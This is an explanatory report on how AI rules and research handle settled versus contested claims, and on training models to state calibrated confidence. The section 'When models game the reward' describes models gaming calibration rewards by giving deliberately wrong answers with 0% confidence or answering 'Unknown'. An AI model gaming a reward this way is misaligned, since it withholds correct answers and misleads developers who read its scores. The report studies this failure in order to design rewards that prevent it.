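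The ranking suits questions with a known answer, but on contested ones it can reward luck. Suppose physicists establish in 2035 that superexchange explains superconductivity in cuprates. A model that flatly said so in 2026 would have given a confident right answer, the best possible outcome, even though it misled readers about the state of physics at the time. The natural fix is to judge both the claim and what the answer conveys about how settled the claim is. "Physicists disagree, and superexchange is one of the leading proposals" would then count as confident and right.

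In one case, OpenAI assigns the status itself. When asked whether it is conscious, a model should say that the question is a matter of debate, and should neither claim nor deny being conscious. OpenAI believes this reflects the current scientific consensus. The rule is a useful precedent because it shows that a developer can specify that a particular claim is contested. But this claim is about OpenAI's own product, so the company has an interest in the answer.

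### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training and says it mostly gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's focus on character with OpenAI's focus on rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to check whether an answer complied. Anthropic is betting that a model that understands the reasons will do better in situations that no rule covers.

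The constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, which means holding and conveying exactly as much confidence as evidence and reasoning support. Anthropic applies this even when it puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI's preference for reliable sources has the same result only if the model can tell when an official source has stopped being reliable. The CDC's vaccine page shows why models need that ability. However, Claude's freedom to disagree with official bodies also allows it to overrule them wrongly.

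Anthropic also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, so that people reach conclusions through their own reasoning. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its opinions could make a whole society think more alike.

Anthropic pairs this with a ban on "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to and tell people things they may not want to hear. The constitution reconciles the two demands by asking for balance on questions where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

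Cowardice is hard to identify because it depends on the motive. An assistant that says "Researchers are still debating this" is being honest if the question is about cuprate superconductors, but cowardly if it is about vaccines. Readers and raters who don't know the field can't tell which it is. The definition of cowardice therefore works only if someone has already determined how well established the claim is.

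### Google, xAI and Microsoft

In its much shorter public guidance for the Gemini assistant, Google says that where there is no clear answer, Gemini should point out that people hold differing views and offer a range of relevant information. Google also gives an example with a settled answer, in which a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should explain that the landing was real, then add that some people believe otherwise and describe their popular arguments. A person who explicitly asks for those arguments should probably get them, but routinely adding popular counterarguments to every settled claim would make many of those claims sound less certain than they are.

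xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One version told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A later one told it to look for sources representing all parties on subjective questions and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. These instructions make Grok less likely to repeat a journalist's overstatement, such as a headline that a physics problem is solved. But they contain nothing like OpenAI's rule on proportional weight, and "all parties" could put a fringe group level with an entire field.

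Companies can also change system prompts overnight. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. A rule that a company trains into a model takes longer to change, so users have more time to notice.

Microsoft published its own draft rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The draft puts human control above capability, and Microsoft does not plan to use a version of it to guide development until 2027.

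### The US rule for AI that agencies buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, which must follow two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

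The wording on uncertainty is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it describes the state of the information rather than the model's confidence in its answer. "Incomplete" corresponds roughly to unknown, and "contradictory" to contested. Answering "I'm not sure" to a question about cuprates would arguably fall short, since it wouldn't reveal that the published evidence conflicts.

The neutrality principle is harder to apply neutrally. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma and names none from the political right. It also criticizes a model that refused to accept misgendering even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, a case OpenAI also uses in its spec. Supporters can argue that the order's examples describe real failures and that its principles are general, while critics can argue that a vendor who wants to keep a contract will pay most attention to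 the ideology the government has named.

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in a December 2025 memorandum. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and must write the two principles into new contracts for language models. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

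The executive order very probably still applies in December 2026, since Trump is still in office and an order stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it. Its effect is less clear. A vendor can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its specification, system prompt or test results, and it doesn't have to report how often its model acknowledges uncertainty when it should.

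### Three questions under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to a settled question, a contested question and a question about values. The entries are interpretations of the published rules, and assistants' actual answers may differ.

| Rules | Do vaccines cause autism? | What causes superconductivity in cuprates? | Should euthanasia be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 text) | No, without false neutrality or an attempt to persuade | Main theories, in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Laws, norms and cultural views, with no stance |
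| Anthropic | No, even if an official body disagrees | Main theories, with Claude's own assessment if useful | Balanced information; Claude may decline to give its view |
| Google | No, perhaps followed by popular arguments for a link | A range of views | A range of views |
| xAI (2025 prompts) | Depends on which sources Grok trusts | Depends on which sources Grok trusts | Sources representing all parties |
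| US procurement rule | No, unless the CDC's page makes the information "contradictory" | Say that the evidence conflicts | No hidden partisan or ideological slant |

On vaccines, the developers' rules mostly lead to the same answer, but it is less clear what the federal rule requires. An official at the health department could point to the CDC's page and argue that a model must acknowledge uncertainty because reliable information is now contradictory. The studies don't support that reading. However, the order doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable, and the agency that disputes the science may also be the customer. A vendor could protect itself by having the model attribute the CDC's position to the CDC.

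On cuprates, all the rules allow a good answer, but only the federal wording clearly requires the model to say that the disagreement lies in the evidence. OpenAI's rule on competing views would produce a fair survey of the theories. Anthropic gives Claude more room to add which theory it finds most convincing. That could help a physicist who wants a second opinion, but a student might mistake it for the view of the field, so Claude would have to make clear which view is its own.

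OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what their models may say about their own views on questions such as euthanasia. OpenAI accepts the reply "I don't have any opinions on that" to a similar question about affirmative action. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. If a model's training does incline it towards one side, Anthropic's approach is more honest, and users know to watch for a slant in the summary that follows.

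The rules also differ on what users must be told when a business changes the default. OpenAI lets a developer build a product that argues for one side of such a question, and acknowledges that users may not know. In a product for a federal agency, the developer would have to make any deliberate ideological slant easy for users to discover.

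## Can a model tell how well established a claim is?

These rules work only if a model can tell a settled claim from a contested one. The model has to infer a claim's status from the text it learned from or from what it finds by searching, because developers don't give it a list of claims with their status.

How often a claim appears in training text is only indirect evidence of how well established it is, because claims are repeated when they are popular as well as when they are proven. Suppose a hundred passages begin "The cause of this illness is", and seventy go on to name a virus while thirty name a toxin. A model that predicts those passages as well as possible will give the virus a probability of 70%, whether seventy laboratories found the virus separately or seventy websites copied one press release.

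Judging a claim by how often it is repeated can also make a settled claim look less established than it is, because researchers stop writing papers about questions they consider closed. Few recent papers argue that insulin treats type 1 diabetes, while a fashionable open question can be the subject of many.

Training text contains better clues than how often a claim is repeated. Textbooks, advertisements and trial reports are written differently, and a model can learn which kind of source tends to make which kind of claim. It can also learn from corrections. People have repeated for decades that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, but so many writers have corrected them that models generally get this right. Hundreds of sellers' pages may promote a migraine supplement without anyone having published a correction. Models should therefore do best on famous myths and worst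 on obscure claims that nobody has disputed.

### Can models recover grades that experts have published?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested this in *ClimateX*, using about 8,000 statements from IPCC reports. They asked models whether the panel's authors had given each statement low, medium, high or very high confidence. The best result was 47% correct, compared with 25% for guessing evenly among the four levels. The models consistently overrated statements that the panel's authors had marked low or medium.

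That error is easy to understand, because without its label a low-confidence finding reads much like any other sentence in an IPCC report. The label also depends on wording, since a vaguer version of the same claim can get a higher confidence label. The models in this test are three years old, and newer ones would probably score higher, partly because they may have memorised the published labels.

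A more recent test used preventive medicine. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts, recommends for or against measures such as cancer screening, or states that the evidence is insufficient. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson (2026) asked a range of models about all the panel's topics. Other models then sorted each answer into one of four groups: for the measure, against it, equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for advice, and stating that evidence is lacking.

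In the first wave of tests, 98% (3,824 of 3,902) of the answers on which the raters agreed were in the equivocating group. In the second wave, with newer models, the figure was about 85%, and the models equivocated less where the panel had been definite. If nearly every answer sounds equally tentative, a user can't tell a screening test that the panel firmly recommends from one that nobody has properly studied.

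The models may have known the recommendations they equivocated about. An answer such as "the panel recommends this, but talk to your doctor" could be counted as equivocating even though it reports the recommendation correctly. Some of the equivocation is probably a habit from training. The recommendations also combine the strength of the evidence with a judgement about benefits and harms, so they are an imperfect measure of how well established a medical claim is.

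Some products already grade the evidence for their answers. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, added ratings from A (strong evidence) to D (minimal) in 2026. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a JAMA study that counted more than 270 million queries to the service from over 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned a decision about a particular patient, and 70% of surgeons' queries were about something other than surgery. Clinicians asking outside their own specialty are the least able to notice a wrong rating.

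In a 2025 evaluation, physicians reviewed the service's recommendations for five patients with common chronic conditions and rated them highly for clarity, relevance and evidence, but this was before the service gave letter grades. Testing the letter grades would mean comparing them with the grades that human reviewers gave the same evidence. Even an accurate D, like a low GRADE rating, would not show whether specialists disagree or have not studied the question.

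### What happens where doctors disagree?

In October 2026 an Israeli study tested whether chatbots can identify when a patient doesn't need a test. Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the health provider Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the study with Stav Andelman of Rabin Medical Center, and it appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine, according to the ynet report *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* ("Asking the chat whether to get tested?") (גואטה, 2026).

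*מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (בליזובסקי, 2026) ("Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests") draws on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. The researchers turned 15 of the campaign's recommendations into 225 clinical scenarios. Some described patients who did not need the test or treatment, while matching scenarios added details that justified it. Without the matching scenarios, a chatbot that always advised against testing would get a perfect score.

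*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six commercial models recommended an unnecessary intervention 5.4% of the time overall and wrongly advised against a necessary one 0.6% of the time. Error rates were much higher for two tests on which medical guidance is disputed. The models recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. For small thyroid lumps found by chance, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound 42.8% of the time.

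These two tests may account for most of the errors. If all 15 recommendations had equal weight in the 5.4% average, these two would account for nearly 90% of the unnecessary recommendations, and the other 13 would have an average error rate below 1%.

The rate of unnecessary recommendations on identical cases also varied between models, from under 10% for some to 80% for others. The advice a patient got would therefore depend heavily on which chatbot they used.

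Ariel's explanation is that the models learned medicine from human writing, "including our less disciplined habits". Repetition is again the problem, because many doctors order electrocardiograms for healthy people, and this practice shows up in case reports and patient forums. A model can learn that the test is common without learning the reasons against it. The Task Force advises against this screening for low-risk adults without symptoms, so some of the disagreement may be between evidence and custom rather than between two readings of the evidence.

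Scoring each recommendation as right or wrong treats the campaign's position as the correct answer, which is a problem when the test is disputed. The best reply about a thyroid lump might be that guidelines usually advise against an ultrasound, that some doctors would still order one, and why. If a model recommends the scan to four users in ten and advises the other six against it, its answers may match the split among doctors quite well, but none of the ten users learns that doctors disagree.

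Guidelines can also differ between countries. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses thirty fictitious cases in which US advice on brain and spine imaging conflicts with another country's. An assistant that gives a patient in France only the US advice may present a local convention as settled medicine.

### Can a model extract consensus from the papers?

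A model can read a field's papers and tally what they support instead of relying on memory. Cheng and colleagues tried this in June 2026 on superconductivity. From 179,538 publications dated 1950 to 2025, they kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 in total. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by 25 examples that experts had scored. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

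Three mechanisms dominated: magnetic fluctuations in which neighbouring atoms have opposite orientations, vibrations of the atoms, and interactions among the electrons alone. On average, each paper gave some support to 1.79 mechanisms, so the field is less divided into camps than a list of rival theories suggests. Support also varied between families of materials. Cuprates are so heavily studied that a single tally for all superconductors would mostly reflect opinion about cuprates.

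Cheng and colleagues then weighted the papers. They multiplied each support score *O* by the paper's citation count *C* and by an average weight for its *N* techniques:

*O*\* = *Z* × *O* × *C* × (1/*N*) × Σ e^(−0.05 × (2026 − *t*))

Here *t* is the year physicists introduced a technique, and *Z* only rescales the totals. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100. A technique from 2016 has a weight of about 0.61 and one from 1986 about 0.14, so the newer one counts roughly four and a half times as much.

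The weighting raised support for waves of electric charge as the mechanism in cuprates, and for a different kind of magnetic fluctuation in heavy-fermion compounds. In single-element superconductors such as lead, it shifted support from atomic vibrations to other mechanisms.

For lead and similar metals, the weighting may have made a settled claim look contested. Atomic vibrations have been the textbook explanation for these metals since 1957, and physicists have little reason to keep publishing highly cited papers on a question they regard as closed. A method that rewards citations and new techniques will therefore make the old answer look weaker. This explanation is simpler than the one Cheng and colleagues suggest, which is that the weighting can bring emerging reinterpretations to light. Because the formula changes the weight of citations and newer techniques at the same time, the combined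 result doesn't show which of them caused a shift.

Cheng and colleagues tested the scores' consistency on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the instructions and the abstracts, varying the randomness of the output and using other OpenAI models. The overall pattern held, though changing the model made the largest difference. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since related models can misread an abstract in the same way.

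The tally also depends on which categories the physicists chose. Their nine mechanisms don't include superexchange, one of the leading proposals for cuprates. Papers that favour it would have to go under magnetic fluctuations, electron interactions or spin liquids, so a user couldn't tell from the tally how much support superexchange has.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it, counts a citation the same way whether the citing paper supports or disputes the cited one, and can't show which mechanism is correct. They also found it hard to reach full consensus, even among themselves, on how to read the literature. An assistant could probably best use the method to show that a dispute exists and who the main parties are, without putting percentages on them.

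### Can a model check a single claim?

Most users ask about one claim at a time. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested agents in October on 718 such claims from five expert-maintained databases. One claim is that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. Another, that one protein activates a second, is false because the curators recorded the opposite effect.

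A system could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain", but the correct answer, based on the curators' records, was always "support" or "refute".

Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, a system that searches for papers, extracts facts and labels each one as supporting, opposing or neutral. It stores these notes outside the model's context window. A small separate program judges whether the notes are sufficient, and the system keeps searching until they are, for up to four rounds. The table compares ProClaim with simpler methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 except the random guesses. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had the same tools for finding papers.

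| Share of answers matching the database | Protein signalling | Cell-to-cell signals | Gene regulation | Nuclear physics | Planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess among three answers | 32% | 34% | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| Model from memory | 63% | 53% | 21% | 5% | 7% |
| Model with five abstracts | 66% | 48% | 60% | 13% | 36% |
| Claude Code | 83% | 74% | 82% | 22% | 55% |
| ProClaim | 80% | 78% | 72% | 52% | 66% |

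The memory scores in the last three columns are low partly because, for those columns, Ai and colleagues removed claims that a model had answered correctly without searching. In nuclear physics, the model answered "uncertain" to 95% of the claims, which was reasonable because it had no sources to consult.

A shallow search helped surprisingly little. On the cell-to-cell signals, the model did slightly worse after reading five abstracts than when it answered from memory. Across the two signalling databases, it agreed with the curators 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had used as a reference, and 52.2% of the time when it read five that a search had returned. In both cases it answered "refute" too often. When it found no support for a claim, it tended to treat the claim as false.

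This is a serious mistake for an assistant, because it turns "I found nothing" into "scientists have shown this is wrong". The test may sometimes score this mistake as correct, because some of its "refute" labels come from entries that curators had removed. A curator can remove an entry because later work disproved it or because nobody had ever demonstrated it properly, and in the second case the claim is unknown rather than false.

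ProClaim matched the databases on 73% of all 718 claims and Claude Code on 68%. Most of that gap comes from how often each system answered "uncertain". Without those answers, both were correct a little over 80% of the time, according to the table's underlying figures. The Claude model ran with extended reasoning switched off and is well behind the best models of December 2026, so the scores are closer to a minimum than to what is now possible.

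ProClaim's notes seemed to help. On a sample of 200 claims, Ai and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence in different forms. The model matched the databases 65% of the time with abstracts, 70% with full texts where available, and 77% with the extracted facts. It may be easier to compare papers using findings labelled by whether they support the claim than by rereading all the papers at once.

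But the set contains no contested claims. A system could get a perfect score without ever recognising an ongoing dispute, and the set has no label for a correct report that specialists are divided.

### Do summaries preserve the status of a finding?

A model can find the right paper and still misstate how well established its result is when summarising it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped limits on whom a finding applied to, turned a past-tense result into a present-tense general truth, or turned a result into a recommendation.

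For the migraine supplement, "patients in three small trials reported fewer attacks" might become "the supplement reduces attacks" and then "people with migraine should take the supplement". Each rewording makes the claim sound more settled, although the evidence is the same.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate tended to make the problem worse. Newer models also did worse than older ones overall, which suggests that general progress doesn't automatically fix this.

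These rates describe models from early 2025 and before, so they shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The measure also concerns how a statement is phrased rather than whether it is true. "Aspirin reduces fever" is a broad generalisation in the present tense, and it is correct because the wider evidence supports it. The same phrasing conveys false certainty when the only evidence is a single study. Instructing a model to keep the past tense and mention who took part is a simple precaution that lets the reader see how narrow the study was.

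### Which errors can search repair?

Search helps most when a model's training data is old, because it can find a report like October's on superconductivity in seconds. Retraining is slower and can damage the model's existing knowledge. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) compared five ways of updating two fairly small open models with new papers. The best method for keeping old knowledge preserved 85.9% of it, the best for learning new claims acquired 71.7% of them, and no method was best at everything. With the larger model, supplying the new abstract along with the question worked better than retraining. The percentages are out of date, but developers still can't retrain a model every time a paper appears.

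Finding a new paper does not show whether specialists accept it. In the first weeks after an announcement, the assistant may find only the paper and its press coverage. It should then give the date and say that specialists haven't had time to respond.

Missing negative results are harder to correct for, because a literature search can't find unpublished trials. Public trial registries help somewhat, because researchers are supposed to register a trial before it begins. If an assistant finds that only three of eight registered trials were published, it has good reason to distrust a favourable average from those three, even though it can't tell the results of the other five. Most laboratory work has no such registry.

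Searching more doesn't help a model that counts papers instead of weighing them. Suppose the three supplement trials, with 90 patients in total, show a benefit of 20 percentage points, and a new trial of 2,000 patients shows none. Three of the four trials show a benefit, but the average weighted by number of patients is less than one percentage point. If the model then retrieves ten more articles about the three small trials, it will only become more confident in the wrong answer.

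Search can help if someone has already weighed the evidence. A good systematic review gives the size and quality of each trial, so an assistant should look for one before reading individual studies. If there is no review, the assistant has to compare the studies itself, checking which ones share data and how each was done. It should then tell the user that the assessment is its own.

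## How is a model trained to match its words to its confidence?

An assistant that gives its own assessment of the evidence also has to convey how likely that assessment is to be right. Most training doesn't teach a model to do this, and some of it makes the model sound surer than it should. Researchers have found several ways to correct this on questions with known answers, all of which rely on some measure of the model's confidence.

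### Three measures of confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model computes for the words of its answer. However, it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim with many possible wordings can have a low probability in each of them, even if the model never contradicts it. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to "True" as the next word.

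Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to have the opposite problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that such a model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning. The words of its final answer are then almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers give the same year, the model's confidence is 70%. The method needs a way to recognise that "New York" and "NYC" are the same answer, and generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found this kind of agreement the most robust of the signals it compared, but computationally intensive.

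Finally, researchers can ask the model to state a percentage. This works even when a company keeps its model's internal probabilities private, and users can read the result. But the percentage is more generated text, and ordinary training does little to make it accurate. If someone asked a model ten times for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", without tools, it might give ten different strings and state 95% confidence in each.

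### Calculating calibration error

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

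Each gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in its group:

(5/10) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (5/10) × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average. Ten answers are too few for a real test, because one more right answer in the 60% group would have closed its gap. Researchers use hundreds or thousands of questions and usually sort the answers into ten or more groups.

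A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the percentages are useful. A model that got the same six questions right but stated 60% for all ten answers would have a calibration error of zero, but its percentages wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "discrimination" for the ability to tell them apart. It can be measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table scores 0.71, while the one that always states 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so even with good confidence scores, many wrong answers have confidence as high as right ones.

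The Brier score, or average squared error, reflects both qualities. It averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is 0.225 for the model in the table and 0.24 for the one that always states 60%. Lower is better, so the more informative model scores better despite its worse calibration.

### Early methods: labelled answers and readers' forecasts

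The obvious way to teach a model to state its confidence is to train it on answers labelled with the right percentage. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They labelled each answer with the percentage of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. If it got 30% of one type right, they labelled all its answers of that type 30%, including the correct ones.

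They then tested the model on different questions, many of which had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its percentages had a squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the probabilities of its words and 0.34 for a single fixed percentage chosen from the training problems. On multiplication and division, its percentages did no better than the fixed one, and the word probabilities did best.

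The model was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers. GPT-3 typically got 65% of them right, compared with 21% of the training problems, and the trained model hadn't fully raised its confidence to match. It had partly learned a general level of confidence rather than how to judge each answer.

Fixed labels also go out of date as a model learns. Yona and colleagues point out that if a model has learned a fact since the label was set, training it to answer "I don't know" teaches it to express doubt about something it knows.

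A long answer makes many claims, each with its own confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judged such answers by how well a reader could use them. They worked with Llama 2, a small model from Meta, in two stages:

1. Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged them into one paragraph that gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the originals made it. Band and colleagues then trained Llama on the merged paragraphs.
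2. A simulated reader read a new paragraph and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The reward was −0.22 if the reader gave the right answer a probability of 80%, and −1.61 if the reader gave it 20%. Llama therefore did best when its wording made the reader confident in the right answer, or at least left the reader undecided when Llama was likely to be wrong. People who read its paragraphs also made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be accurate. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test doesn't show how people combine a model's hedges with their own beliefs.

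One of the sample biographies shows a weakness of the method. Asked about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African. The hedge reflected the model's doubt but falsely implied that he was born in one of those two countries. An assistant could make the same mistake by reporting a dispute between two theories when most specialists favour a third.

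### Rewarding accurate percentages

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. On questions with known answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

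Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward:

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

Here *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The table shows what happens when a model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
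| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The expected reward is highest when the model states 60%. To see that this holds for any chance *p* of being right, weight the two outcomes by how likely they are:

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × (−*q*²) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any misstatement of confidence lowers the expected reward. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Switching from an answer that is 60% likely to be right to one that is 70% likely raises the best expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

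Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule, and weather forecasters have used the squared error as one since 1950.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

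The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinarily trained model to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The results were weaker on six tests unlike the training questions. The average calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so their percentages added up to more than 100%. A developer can't assume that a model trained on trivia and mathematics will state accurate percentages about medicine.

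### When models game the reward

Small changes to the reward can ruin it. If a developer drops the reward for correctness and keeps only the squared error, a model can get the best possible score, zero, every time by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model got 95% of easy mathematics problems right under the ordinary reward, but almost none when it was rewarded only for calibration.

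A subtler failure occurs if the developer keeps the reward for correctness but doubles the weight of the squared error. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.40 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on hard questions with missing paragraphs and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. Towards the end of training, models under rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a developer who looked only at calibration error could mistake for appropriate caution.

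Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards rule out this kind of gaming, including the one that Damani and colleagues used. Other rewards in this group treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under one of them, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses about 0.08 by stating 80% and about 0.04 by stating 40%. A developer might prefer that for a medical assistant, where overstatement does more harm. But this reward cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in one mathematics set, although in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

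A possible explanation, proposed by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, is that improving accuracy and calibration can require conflicting changes to a model. This is compatible with the proof above, because the proof describes the best possible model, not the small steps by which training approaches it. Ma and colleagues separated the two objectives and matched the accuracy of ordinary training with much less overconfidence.

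Other researchers have extended the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, so an answer that looks sound but was reached by doubtful steps can get a lower percentage. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to spread probability over several answers. That format would suit a question with several leading theories, but the reward still depends on knowing which answer is right.

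### Faithful hedging

Assistants usually express doubt in words rather than percentages, so researchers also study *faithful hedging*, hedging that matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a model that is equally likely to produce two contradictory answers and so should hedge whichever one it gives.

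*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a common score that compares how decisive each sentence sounds with the model's confidence in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first, "She was born in Vienna", sounds 0.95 decisive, but only six of ten repeated answers agree with it, so the model's confidence is 0.60 and the gap is 0.35. The second, "She probably trained as a chemist", sounds 0.70 decisive and the model's confidence is 0.75, so the gap is 0.05. The average gap is 0.20, and the answer scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

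In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested a range of models on factual questions and found them poor at matching their words to their confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match) between a model's certainty about political statements and how assertive its explanations were. They measured this "internal" certainty by asking the model for a score and adjusting it against known answers, so the mismatch was between that adjusted score and the model's prose.

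They also asked 467 Americans to rate how assertive the explanations sounded, and the ratings correlated at about 0.15 with the model's certainty. The correlation was low partly because the researchers had a model rewrite each explanation to sound more and less assertive. But it was still only 0.08 to 0.22 among explanations at the same level of assertiveness, so readers had little chance of guessing the model's certainty from its tone.

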